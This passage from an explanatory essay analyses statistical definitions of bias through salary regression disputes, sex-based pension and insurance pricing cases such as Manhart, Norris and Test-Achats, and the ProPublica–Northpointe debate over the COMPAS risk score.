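| Women, four years of training | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Women, no training | 15 | 45 | 60 |

Among trained staff, men earn $55,000 on average and women $52,500. Among untrained staff, the averages are $47,500 and $45,000. Direct regression therefore shows women underpaid by $2,500. But among staff earning $60,000, men average 3 years of training and women 2.5, and among staff earning $40,000, men average 1.5 years and women 1. Women have half a year less training than equally paid men, so reverse regression shows the firm favouring women.

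We can express the second result in dollars too. Among people of the same sex, those on the higher salary have 1.5 years more training, so half a year of training corresponds to a third of the $20,000 salary difference. By this measure, the firm underpays men by about $6,700.

Real data often show the same pattern. *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination* (Goldberger, 1984) cites census figures on American men's incomes in 1959. Among men who had finished high school and gone no further, median income was $5,529 for white men and $3,735 for others. Yet among men with incomes of $3,000 to $4,000, white men also had more schooling, a median of 9.5 years compared with 8.7.

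### Conway and Roberts's bank

*Reverse Regression, Fairness, and Employment Discrimination* (Conway and Roberts, 1983) makes the best-known case for reverse regression. It covers 274 people employed by a Chicago bank in 1976, only 37 of them women. Direct regression on education, experience, seniority and age showed men earning about 16% more than women with the same qualifications. For the reverse regression, Conway and Roberts combined these qualifications into a single index, weighting each by its effect on pay in the direct regression. Men and women with equal salaries had almost the same index. The difference was equivalent to a 3% pay advantage for men, which could easily be due to chance.

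Conway and Roberts argued that a statistician never sees all the qualifications an employer considers. If men are ahead on the recorded qualifications, they may also be ahead on unrecorded ones, such as the quality of their earlier work. Direct regression would then attribute to sex a difference in pay that is due to the missing qualifications. They thought reverse regression avoided this problem.

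They also made an ethical argument, which doesn't depend on missing data. In their view, whether men and women with equal pay are equally qualified is a legitimate question of fairness in its own right, however the employer sets pay.

### Birnbaum's demand for agreement

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum held that systematic discrimination requires women both to earn less than equally qualified men and to be more qualified than equally paid men. A study of salaries at the University of Illinois in 1976 had compared 119 men and 153 women on the faculty, matched by department. Men earned about $2,000 more than women with the same number of publications, but women had published about two fewer articles in five years than men with the same salary.

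*Reply to McLaughlin* (Birnbaum, 1981) starts from a model without bias. It has the same form as Millsap's, but quality of work replaces ability, salary replaces performance, and measured qualifications replace the score. Sex is related to salary and qualifications only through quality. If men's work is better on average in this model, women will earn less than men with the same qualifications and also have fewer qualifications than men with the same salary.

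The invented firm fits this model exactly. Suppose 66% of the men and 34% of the women do good work, and training and pay each match the quality of someone's work 82% of the time, regardless of sex. The expected counts are then those in the table, even though men and women who do equally good work have the same chance of the higher salary.

Birnbaum's test guards against false accusations, but it can miss a great deal of discrimination. In Birnbaum's example, measured qualifications have a correlation of 0.9 with salary and 0.2 with sex. The model without bias allows a correlation between sex and salary of 0.18 to 0.222, so only a small bias could go undetected. But in the invented firm, training and pay have a correlation of only 0.4, and the permitted range is 0.08 to 0.5. Even if three-quarters of the men and a quarter of the women had the higher salary, with no change in anyone's training,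 the test might not reject the model.

The 1959 census figures wouldn't meet Birnbaum's test for discrimination either, even though they predate the Civil Rights Act by five years. When records don't show discrimination in both directions, that is therefore weak evidence that there was none, particularly if the recorded qualifications are only loosely related to pay.

### Goldberger's three accounts of how pay is set

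Goldberger, an econometrician, asked when each regression gives the right answer. In each of three models, pay equals the employer's assessment of a worker's productivity plus a premium for being a man, and the records capture that assessment imperfectly. The models differ in how recorded qualifications relate to productivity.

In the first model, qualifications cause productivity. For instance, training makes a clerk more productive. The employer also considers things that aren't in the records. Direct regression is right as long as those unrecorded things are, on average, the same for men and women with the same recorded qualifications. Missing information alone doesn't bias it, contrary to what many advocates of reverse regression had claimed.

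In the second model, qualifications are only indicators of productivity. The employer judges ability in some other way, perhaps by watching people work, and able people tend to have more education. In that case, reverse regression is correct and direct regression overstates the premium.

The third model treats each recorded qualification as a noisy measure of a true one, which in turn affects productivity. The file might show years of experience, for example, while the employer knows how much of it was relevant. Neither regression is reliable in this case. Goldberger worked through a numerical example of each model with a true premium of 1:

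| Recorded qualifications are | Direct regression | Reverse regression |
|---|---|---|
| causes of productivity | 1.00 | −1.50 |
| indicators of productivity | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| noisy measures of its causes | 2.33 | 1.27 |

In the first row, reverse regression indicates discrimination against men even though the employer favours them. The third row is a counterexample to the suggestion that the truth must lie between the two estimates, since both are too high.

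For the invented firm, the first model implies that women are underpaid by $2,500, the second implies that men are underpaid by about $6,700, and Birnbaum's model implies that neither group is underpaid. The table of counts is the same in all three cases, so further analysis of it could not determine which model is correct.

Even under the second model, reverse regression is justified only if pay has no random element. Otherwise, it understates discrimination against women. Birnbaum (1985) gives good reasons to expect a random element in faculty pay, including outside offers, negotiating skill, department heads' fallible judgment, and the luck of having a good year when the university's budget does too. Birnbaum also considers direct regression's assumption implausible, because no count of publications perfectly measures the quality of someone's work.

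The second model can be tested when there are several qualifications. If each is merely an indicator of productivity, a separate reverse regression on each should give the same premium, apart from chance. For the Chicago bank, Goldberger obtained six estimates, which ranged from men earning about a third as much as equally productive women to men earning more than four times as much, but a statistical test couldn't reject the model. The sample included so few women that this result probably reflects the imprecision of the estimates more than how the bank set pay.

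A larger study gave a clearer result. Kamalich and Polachek (1982) had used reverse regressions on 4,542 people from a national survey to argue that there was no clear-cut discrimination in favour of men or white workers. But the separate estimates from schooling, job tenure and experience differed far more than chance would explain, so Goldberger judged the reverse regressions useless as evidence about discrimination in that sample. Green and Ferber (1984), in *Employment Discrimination*, applied the same test to faculty salaries at a large university and found that their 11 estimates were statistically inconsistent with each other and with the estimate from the combined index.

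Goldberger largely defeats the claim that reverse regression corrects for missing qualifications, but he deliberately leaves aside Conway and Roberts's ethical argument. The example of Phelps's employer shows why that argument needs a separate answer. Suppose a court could see exactly what each worker in A and B produced. A direct comparison would show equally productive members of B earning $5 less on average, while a reverse comparison would show equally paid members of A and B producing the same on average. The two comparisons would disagree even though no qualification is missing.

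If the court had only the test scores, both comparisons would count against the employer. Members of B earn $5 less than members of A with the same score, and members of B who earn $95 a day score 10 points higher than members of A with the same pay. An employer whom Aigner and Cain consider innocent of economic discrimination would meet Birnbaum's demand.

### What courts and economists did with it

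Goldberger observed that reverse regression obviously appealed to employers because it usually pointed to less discrimination, and that they had already used it in lawsuits. But direct regression remained the standard form of proof. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) quotes a federal appeals court that wrote in 1989 that plaintiffs in sex discrimination cases typically use regression "to isolate the influence of gender" on decisions such as salary. The court said the first step is to list all the legitimate factors that might explain the decisions.

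Courts therefore heard the concern about missing qualifications mostly as an objection to direct regression. In *Wilkins v. University of Houston* (1981), an appeals court rejected a claim about faculty pay because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that their regression model as a whole was valid. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that a regression can help prove discrimination even if it omits some measurable factors. Another appeals court then ordered a lower court to reconsider *Sobel v. Yeshiva University*, a case brought by women on the faculty of a medical school.

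Hersch and Bullock, in *The Use and Misuse of Econometric Evidence in Employment Discrimination Cases*, examined 78 cases under the Civil Rights Act and found that plaintiffs were less likely to win if the employer criticized their regression for omitted variables, a small sample or a lack of statistical significance, even when the criticism was spurious. Goldberger's first model shows why pointing to an omitted variable isn't enough. The employer should also have to give a reason to think that the variable differs between men and women with the same recorded qualifications.

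Reverse regression still has defenders. Kapsalis (2020), in *Wage Discrimination*, argues that the choice between the methods depends on what one assumes about how employers set wages, and that direct regression assumes they pay people according to their qualifications. This is close to Goldberger's conclusion, although Goldberger put the burden of proof on those who use the reverse method. The statistician Arthur Dempster was more sceptical of the whole exercise, and argued in *Employment Discrimination and Statistical Science* (1988) that any estimate of discrimination has to be adjusted using knowledge from outside the data, such as how managers at the firm actually decide on raises.

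Many economists eventually turned to other methods. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) describe regressions of this kind as a very indirect test for discrimination, and add that people may choose how much education to get partly because of the discrimination they expect at work. If women train less because they expect a firm to pass them over for promotion, comparing them with equally trained men hides part of the harm, and comparing them with equally paid men makes the firm appear to favor women.

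## Pensions and insurance: when an accurate group average is unlawful

In the salary lawsuits, the parties disputed whether an employer had considered sex at all. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer openly did, and both sides agreed that its statistics were accurate. The Department paid men and women of the same age, seniority and salary the same monthly pension for life. Women's pensions would cost more because its 2,000 female employees would live, on average, a few years longer than its 10,000 male employees, so it required women to contribute 14.84% more each month. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this violated Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.

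### A fund with twenty members

Suppose ten men and ten women retire at 65 on pensions of $10,000 a year, each dies at 75, 85 or 95, and money earns no interest.

| | Die at 75 | Die at 85 | Die at 95 | Average cost of a pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 4 | 4 | 2 | $180,000 |
| Women | 3 | 3 | 4 | $210,000 |
| Total paid to each person | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | |

If the fund charges each man $180,000 and each woman $210,000, each sex pays what its pensions cost. These prices are unbiased given the prediction. But a man and a woman who both die at 85 receive $200,000 each, although the woman paid $30,000 more. The gap is the same if they both die at 75 or 95.

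A common price of $195,000 removes that gap but creates another, because women now cost the fund $30,000 more than men who pay the same price. Both gaps equal the full difference between the group averages. In Kelley's formula, β is zero here because sex is the only information the fund has that predicts its members' lifespans.

In a fund with five men for every woman, like the Department's, the common price would be $185,000. Each man would pay $5,000 more than under separate prices, and each woman $25,000 less.

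### Individuals and classes

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, began with the wording of Title VII, which forbids discrimination against "any individual". Many women die younger than the average man. Those women had taken home smaller paychecks because of their sex and would get nothing in return. Stevens compared them to a tall woman applying for a job that requires height. An employer may not reject her because women are shorter on average, since "even a true generalization about the class" is not a good enough reason to disqualify someone it doesn't fit.

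The Department replied that without the surcharge, men would subsidize women. Stevens answered that in group insurance, better risks always subsidize worse ones, and that only habit makes one subsidy seem less fair than another. Unmarried workers, for instance, subsidize the pensions of married ones. Around 1950, a 20-year-old American man could expect to live to 70.9 if he was married and 60.6 if he was divorced. The Department also charged men and women equally for death benefits, which by its own reasoning was unfair to women, because those benefits are worth less to people who live longer.

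Stevens also considered race. A white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 6.3 years longer than a nonwhite baby, but he wrote that the Civil Rights Act could not reasonably be read to let employers adjust take-home pay for that difference.

The Department also argued that it had based the surcharge on longevity, not sex. The majority called this defence specious, because the surcharge matched employees' sex exactly but their lifespans only roughly. With equal contributions and equal monthly benefits, by contrast, the total each retiree receives depends on how long that person actually lives.

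Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented, joined by Justice William Rehnquist. Burger argued that an employer can measure an applicant's height or strength, but nobody can know a worker's lifespan until the pension has ended. He considered sex a reliable stand-in for all the causes of the difference in longevity, including the unknown ones, so using it treated women "as individually as it is possible to do". Justice Harry Blackmun, who agreed with the judgment but not with most of the majority's reasoning, also thought it unrealistic to demand individual analysis in insurance.

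The dissent is right that the comparison with height is weak. While the Department was collecting contributions, nobody could identify which women would die early. But the example of race is much stronger, because lifespans are just as unpredictable when an employer sorts people by race. Burger replied in a footnote that the statutory exemption he relied on covered only sex, which gives no statistical reason to treat race and sex differently. The justices' underlying disagreement was about which facts an employer may count as relevant, a question that Kelley's formula also leaves open.

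The Court ordered no refunds because pension administrators could reasonably have believed the surcharge was lawful. It also said that an employer could set aside equal sums for men and women and let each retiree buy the largest pension available on the open market.

### The overlap argument

Critics of sex-based pensions made a statistical argument by pairing men and women who died at the same age. *The End of Sex Discrimination in Employer-Operated Pension Plans* (1979), a note in the *Duke Law Journal*, cites the economist Barbara Bergmann for the estimate that 84% of men's and women's ages at death overlap. In the invented fund, we can pair three men and three women who die at 75, three of each who die at 85, and two of each who die at 95, which accounts for eight of the ten members of each sex. The two remaining men die younger than the two remaining women, who die at 95. These four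 people produce the entire difference in cost, but the fund charges all ten women for it.

Campbell and Munnell (2002), in *Sex and 401(k) Plans*, put the overlap at 86% for Americans who had reached 65. Munnell (2019), in *Should Annuities Pay Out the Same for Men and Women?*, gives 80% and concludes that men and women should receive the same payments.

The usual reply is that the fund must set its prices before anyone knows who belongs to which pair. At that point, every woman has a higher expected cost than a man, including the eight whose deaths will match a man's.

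The overlap argument illustrates the gap given the truth, but the size of the overlap matters less than it seems. Pricing by any classification that predicts death imperfectly means that some people who die at the same age pay different prices. Smokers and non-smokers also overlap, so the argument would count against charging them different prices too. An objection to sex-based prices in particular requires the further premise that sex is an improper basis for prices. The majority in *Manhart* took that premise from the statute.

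The *Duke* note reports a federal court's finding that only 16% of women outlive their male counterparts. This figure is also easy to misread, because it holds only if women and men are paired so that as many pairs as possible die at the same age. In the invented fund, pairing people this way leaves 20% of women outliving the men they are paired with. If we instead pick a woman and a man at random, she outlives him 44% of the time, he outlives her 24% of the time, and otherwise they die at the same age.

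### Equal contributions and unequal pensions

The Los Angeles plan fixed the pension and varied the contribution, while Arizona's plan for state employees varied the pension for a given contribution. Employees could put part of their pay into retirement policies from insurers chosen by the state, all of which paid women less per month than men for the same contributions. Nathalie Norris, who was setting aside $199.50 a month, would have received $320 a month for life, while a man who had invested the same amount would have received $354, according to Education Week (1983).

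Arizona argued that the two policies were worth the same. To value a policy, an actuary multiplies each future payment by the probability that the retiree will be alive to receive it, adjusts for interest and adds up the results. Norris's payments were smaller, but a woman was more likely to live to collect them. A five-to-four majority of the U.S. Supreme Court replied in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983) that the values were equal only if one had already used sex to predict how long people live, which Title VII forbids employers to do. With the same survival probabilities for both policies, Norris's is worth about 10% less.

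Justice Lewis Powell pointed out in his dissent that insurance exists because nobody can predict how long one person will live, so insurers have to rely on groups. He thought using accurate tables was not "discrimination in any normal understanding of that term".

People often object that generalizations are needlessly coarse. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter in a machine learning textbook, gives the example of excluding women from firefighting when the fire service could give every applicant a fitness test. No such test exists for lifespan, which supports Powell. But Arizona's insurers made little effort to be precise, since their tables used only age and sex and ignored smoking, drinking, weight and medical history.

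Powell also cited a Labor Department estimate that equal benefits would cost at least $85 million to $93 million a year nationally. If employers had to raise women's benefits to men's level instead of using a common table, the cost would be $428 million to $676 million. A different five-justice majority limited the ruling to benefits from future contributions.

The ruling did not cover policies bought on the open market. Arizona had already stopped offering lifetime pensions after losing in the appeals court, so employees who wanted one had to withdraw their savings, pay tax on them and buy a policy privately. Campbell and Munnell report that every state except Montana let insurers vary the payments on these policies by sex. In 2001, $100,000 bought a 65-year-old woman $695 a month and a man of the same age $740. By 2019, Munnell found quotes of $532 for women and $556 for men. This exception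 has become more important as employers have replaced traditional pensions with savings plans that pay a lump sum at retirement.

Extending the rule to private sales might not help women much. If insurers expected mainly long-lived women to buy at a common price, they might set it close to the price women already pay, and men would pay more. Insurers call this problem adverse selection. It is less serious in a compulsory workplace plan, because employees can't leave the plan without leaving the job. Los Angeles had charged men and women equal contributions since 1975 and could not cite any employees who had left because of it.

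### The *Test-Achats* ruling

European law once made a similar distinction. Campbell and Munnell note that a 1996 directive required workplace pensions to treat the sexes equally but excluded insurance contracts to which the employer was not a party. A 2004 directive extended equal treatment to insurance sold to the public, but let member states keep sex-based premiums if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk.

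The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged this exemption. In March 2011, the EU Court of Justice ruled that an exemption with no time limit contradicted the directive's aim of equal premiums, and declared the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012. As in *Manhart*, accurate statistics did not make the practice lawful. But the European ruling also covered policies that people buy for themselves, such as car insurance.

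Insurers could still use characteristics correlated with sex. Stephen McDonald (2015) compared British car insurance quotes before and after the change. Among young drivers, quotes for male-dominated occupations rose relative to those for female-dominated ones. A ban on asking about sex therefore doesn't necessarily remove its influence on prices.

### Three ways to set a premium

Suppose a car insurer has 1,000 male and 1,000 female customers, all of them engineers or nurses. Within each occupation, men's claims cost $200 a year more than women's on average, and engineers' claims cost $100 more than those of nurses of the same sex. The insurer could set premiums in three ways:

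| | Male engineers (800) | Female engineers (200) | Male nurses (200) | Female nurses (800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate price | $700 | $500 | $600 | $400 |
| Unawareness price | $660 | $660 | $440 | $440 |
| Discrimination-free price | $600 | $600 | $500 | $500 |

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, compare these approaches. In terms of this example, they are:

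- Best-estimate price: E[cost | occupation, sex]
- Unawareness price: E[cost | occupation]
- Discrimination-free price: the best-estimate prices for men and women in an occupation, averaged using each sex's share of all customers

Engineers pay $220 more than nurses under the unawareness price, which ignores sex, even though occupation itself accounts for only $100. The other $120 comes from the inference that an engineer is probably a man. The discrimination-free price removes this inference by assuming the same proportions of men and women in both occupations. To calculate this price, the insurer needs to know how sex affects claims, so it has to collect information that it may not use to set an individual's premium.

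Of the three prices, only the best estimate is unbiased between the sexes given the prediction. Under the other two, men cost the insurer $200 more than women who pay the same premium. The discrimination-free price also undercharges engineers by $60 on average and overcharges nurses by the same amount, so a competitor could profit by offering nurses a lower price. It still charges men an average of $580 and women $520, because more of the men are engineers.

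Removing proxies also doesn't guarantee any of the usual criteria for fairness between groups. Lindholm and colleagues imagine an insurer that uses two permitted characteristics. One determines a customer's average claims, and the other determines only how widely the claims vary around that average. Once the insurer knows both, group membership doesn't help predict claims, so the researchers regard a price equal to average claims as clearly non-discriminatory. But if both characteristics are correlated with group membership, that price violates independence, separation and sufficiency.

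The price fails sufficiency only because the spread of claims differs between groups. Customers who pay the same price have the same average claims in every group, so the price is unbiased given the prediction when we compare averages, as insurers usually do. The failure of separation is more serious, because customers with equal claims can pay different average prices depending on their group.

Some permitted facts are also hard to interpret without the forbidden fact of a customer's sex. Lindholm and colleagues report that European Commission guidelines accept waist-to-hip ratio as a factor in health insurance. But the typical ratio differs between men and women, so an insurer has to know a customer's sex to tell whether their ratio is high.

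### What the law holds fixed

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral rule that disproportionately harms one group and that the employer can't justify by the needs of the job. EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and it permits the indirect kind if the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

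The pension surcharge was disparate treatment, and sex-based premiums would be direct discrimination. An unawareness price is harder to classify. If an insurer chose occupation to charge men more, it would be intentionally treating them differently. If it used occupation because engineers' claims cost more, a European court would ask whether that justified the disadvantage to men. Actuaries often use "indirect discrimination" more narrowly than the law does, to mean inferring a protected characteristic from permitted ones.

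The ban on disparate treatment doesn't correspond to either sense of "unbiased". The test in *Manhart* was whether the employer would have treated the person differently "but for that person's sex". The Department's surcharge fails this test even though it is unbiased given the prediction, and so does the pay policy of Phelps's employer. But separate cut-offs that equalize error rates also fail it, and Congress banned them for employment tests in 1991. The law therefore prevents the use of group membership to achieve either kind of unbiasedness, and leaves in place whatever gaps a group-blind rule produces. In the pension fund, a group-blind price treated people with equal lifespans equally, but only because everyone paid the same. The unawareness price for car insurance is also blind to sex, but it is biased in both senses.

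Disparate impact cases usually begin by comparing groups' selection rates, without holding either the truth or the prediction fixed. Federal guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's as a warning sign. In Cole's Case B, a single cut-off admitted 4.5% of the minority and 23.9% of the majority, which would be far below that threshold. An employer with such figures could defend the test by showing that it predicts performance, which is close to holding the prediction fixed. The applicants could still win by identifying an equally useful method with less disparate impact.

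The law has no separate step for the complaint that able applicants from one group are rejected more often than equally able applicants from another. That complaint matters mainly as a reason to look for a better test.

In *Manhart*, the Department's side also suggested that equal contributions would have an unlawful disparate impact on men. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that even a completely neutral practice will affect one group more than another and that this alone doesn't prove discrimination.

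### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows and to give its enforcement low priority. He argued in the order that such liability pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. The history of the General Aptitude Test Battery gives this argument some support. The Employment Service adjusted scores by race partly because employers feared having to defend the test. But an employer can also reduce disparate impact by finding a more accurate test, without adjusting scores by race.

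The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close their remaining disparate-impact cases by the end of September 2025. In December, the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in programmes that receive federal money. In January 2026, the housing department proposed to withdraw its own disparate-impact rules.

These measures didn't change Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to include disparate impact. Workers can still sue private employers under it, but without the Commission they have to gather the evidence themselves. A rejected applicant rarely has the hiring records needed to compare selection rates, let alone to check how well a test predicts performance in each group.

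## The COMPAS risk score

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a risk score that a company called Northpointe sold to courts and prison services. The news organization ProPublica used Florida's open-records laws to obtain one county's COMPAS predictions about criminal defendants and compared them with later arrests. In May 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, and Northpointe denied it. Both sides used the same records, and the main figures on each side were correct.

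### ProPublica's analysis

Broward County used COMPAS mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. Most defendants answered a questionnaire when they arrived at the jail, and the software produced several scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of committing any new offence. Northpointe, the company now called equivant, labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Race is not an input. The formula is secret, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a critical article of January 2018, says that most of the 137 questionnaire items concern a person's needs and don't affect the risk score.

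ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial, and searched public records up to 1 April 2016. A person counted as reoffending if they had a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. The main comparison covers 7,214 people and treats medium and high scores together as "higher risk". For Black and white defendants, the counts were these:

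| | Higher risk | Low risk | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, new arrest | 1,369 | 532 | 1,901 |
| Black, no new arrest | 805 | 990 | 1,795 |
| White, new arrest | 505 | 461 | 966 |
| White, no new arrest | 349 | 1,139 | 1,488 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they had a new arrest. Among those who did not, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants higher risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk.

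ProPublica also ran a regression to compare defendants of the same sex and age group who had similar criminal histories and charges and the same later outcome. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. Because COMPAS does not use race as an input, this gap must come from characteristics that the regression omitted or measured coarsely (it sorted ages into three bands, for example). The regression can't show whether those characteristics help predict new arrests.

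### Northpointe's answer

Northpointe compared defendants who had received the same rating. Among those rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so the label meant much the same for both groups. In its reply, the company called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. It added that such rates are of no practical use to officials. A judge deciding on bail knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will be arrested again, and so can't tell which defendants a false positive rate applies to.

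ProPublica responded by quoting Gelman, who said the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but "from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased". ProPublica also compared the number of flags with the number of new arrests, the comparison Miconi uses to measure harshness. COMPAS rated 59% of Black defendants higher risk, but 51% were arrested again. For white defendants, the figures were 35% and 39%.

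The same response mixed up the two readings when it said that 45% of higher-risk Black defendants were misclassified. The 45% is the share of Black defendants with no new arrest who had been rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* makes a similar mistake when it states that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. ProPublica inferred this from likelihood ratios, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. A higher-risk label multiplies the odds of a new arrest by 2.23 for white defendants and by 1.61 for Black defendants. But the odds before the label were 0.65 for white defendants and 1.06 for Black defendants, so the odds after it are 1.45 and 1.70. These correspond to probabilities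 of 59% and 63%, which ProPublica had itself published.

Outside researchers confirmed Northpointe's reading of the columns. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, applied essentially Cleary's standard from educational testing to 5,278 of the defendants. Among those with low scores, 29% of white defendants and 35% of Black defendants were arrested again. The rates were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high scores. Adding race to a regression that already included the score did not significantly improve its predictions.

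They also accused ProPublica of getting its regression backwards, since a score comes before the arrest it is supposed to predict. But the order of events doesn't determine which regression to run. The two regressions test different things, as direct and reverse regression did in the salary cases. Regressing arrests on scores tests whether people with the same score behaved alike, while regressing scores on arrests tests whether people who behaved alike got the same score.

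In *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (2016), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues found that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of seven reoffended. They thought it would be hard to call a rule fair if a seven meant a different chance of reoffending depending on the defendant's race. But they didn't dismiss the error rates, and suggested replacing money bail with measures such as electronic monitoring so that fewer people would be jailed because of a mistaken prediction.

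### How each side's figures imply the other's

In Chouldechova's identity, the false positive rate is the product of three numbers, all of which we can take from the table of counts:

| | Odds of a new arrest | Wrong flags per correct flag | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.06 | 0.59 | 72% | 45% |
| White defendants | 0.65 | 0.69 | 52% | 23% |

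The first column comes from the base rates, 51.4% and 39.4%. The second restates Northpointe's predictive values and slightly favours Black defendants, because a flag was more often right for them. Their false positive rate is therefore higher because their base rate is higher and because COMPAS flagged a larger share of those who went on to a new arrest.

If COMPAS had met Northpointe's standard perfectly, the gaps in error rates that ProPublica reported would have been wider. Suppose that, in both racial groups, 62% of defendants labeled higher risk and 32% of those labeled low risk had been arrested again, matching the averages for the two groups combined. To match the base rates, COMPAS would have had to rate 65% of Black defendants and 25% of white defendants higher risk. The false positive rates would then have been 51% for Black defendants and 16% for white defendants, and the false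 negative rates 21% and 61%.

If COMPAS had instead made errors at the same rates for Black defendants as for white defendants, it would have labeled as higher-risk 994 of the 1,901 Black defendants who had a new arrest and 421 of the 1,795 who didn't. The label would have been right 70% of the time for Black defendants and 59% of the time for white defendants. A judge who treated it the same way for both groups would have been too lenient on Black defendants or too harsh on white ones.

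### Cut-offs, follow-up and arrests

Northpointe objected that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the false positive rates. ProPublica had relied on the company's guide, according to which medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies" than low ones. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap shrank from 21 percentage points to 11, but the rate for Black defendants went from twice the rate for white defendants to three times. Flores and colleagues found similar false positive rates at this cut-off, and false negative rates of 62% for Black defendants and 80% for white defendants.

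They also complained that Northpointe developed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. If that is true, the complaint is mainly a criticism of Broward County, which used the scores before trial anyway.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the assessment dates and discovered a more serious mistake in how ProPublica handled follow-up time. Nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have had two full years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped such people if they had no new arrest but kept 998 who did. Removing those 998 lowers the two-year rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

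The false positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, and the false negative rates barely change. But if the false negative rate stays at about 37%, the predictive value, which is the share of higher-risk labels that are correct, falls from 61% to about 52%. The mistake therefore distorted the kind of figure Northpointe relied on more than it distorted ProPublica's headline finding. If the extra people were spread evenly, the predictive values would be about 54% for Black defendants and 50% for white defendants, still 4 points apart.

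Survival analysis doesn't need a fixed two-year window because it follows each person for as long as the records allow. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) follows defendants from their first release until a new arrest, a return to custody for another reason, or the end of the data. In ProPublica's survival analysis, which left out time in jail, Black defendants had higher rearrest rates in every risk category. By Northpointe's standard, COMPAS was therefore, if anything, slightly lenient towards them.

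That conclusion depends on treating arrests as a fair record of crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warned that police may arrest Black people more often than white people who commit the same offences, because of heavier policing in Black neighbourhoods or bias in the decision to arrest. Even a small difference of this kind could change the result. Suppose a tenth of the Black defendants with a new arrest would have had none if police had treated them like white defendants. Counting them as having no new arrest lowers the predictive value for Black defendants from 63% to 57%, below the 59% for white defendants, and raises their false positive rate from 45% to 47%. COMPAS would then be biased against Black defendants by both sides' measures.

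Nobody knows the right correction, and the records also miss every offence that leads to no arrest. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) used three methods intended to isolate the effect of race and estimated a bias of 12% to 19% against Black and Hispanic people in the COMPAS dataset. Such estimates are reliable only if the data include everything else that differs between the groups, which is doubtful with records this sparse.

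### The same records by sex

Downey, in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), an excerpt from a data science textbook, compares men and women among the same 7,214 defendants, with the same cut-off:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 5,819 | 1,395 |
| Base rate | 47.3% | 35.7% |
| False positive rate | 32.4% | 32.1% |
| False negative rate | 37.1% | 39.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.5% | 51.3% |
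| New arrests among those rated low risk | 33.0% | 24.3% |

The result for sex is almost the reverse of the result for race. The error rates nearly match, but women labeled higher-risk are arrested again much less often than men with the same label. The label multiplies the odds of a new arrest by about 1.9 for both sexes, but the odds start at 0.90 for men and 0.56 for women. Across the scale, women get scores one or two points higher than men with the same actual risk.

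Downey calculated that for the labels to have the same predictive values for both sexes, the cut-off would have to be about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women. A man with a score of 4 would then count as higher risk, while a woman with a score of 6 would not. The false positive rates would be 39% for men and 9% for women, and the false negative rates would be 31% for men and 74% for women.

The pattern also appears in a model other than Northpointe's. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) includes a new model trained on the ProPublica data. Its error rates for men and women differed by at most 2.5 percentage points, while its predictive values differed by 17 points.

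COMPAS is roughly even-handed between the sexes but harsh on Black defendants if the standard is equal error rates, and roughly even-handed between the races but harsh on women if the standard is equal predictive values. Neither side in the original dispute applied its own standard to both race and sex.

When ProPublica compared men and women, it switched to predictive values. It reported that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women, and warned that officials might overlook the difference. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County didn't use. Two of ProPublica's other measures do count against COMPAS here. In its regression, women were 19% more likely than comparable men to get a medium or high score. COMPAS also rated 42% of women higher risk, although only 36% had a new arrest.

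Flores and colleagues made the opposite omission by not commenting on a sex difference in their own results. The regression they used to clear COMPAS of racial bias also included sex, and women's odds of a new arrest were only 0.61 times those of men of the same age, race and score. By the standard they had accused ProPublica of ignoring, this is evidence of bias against women, and the difference is much larger than the one they had tested for race.

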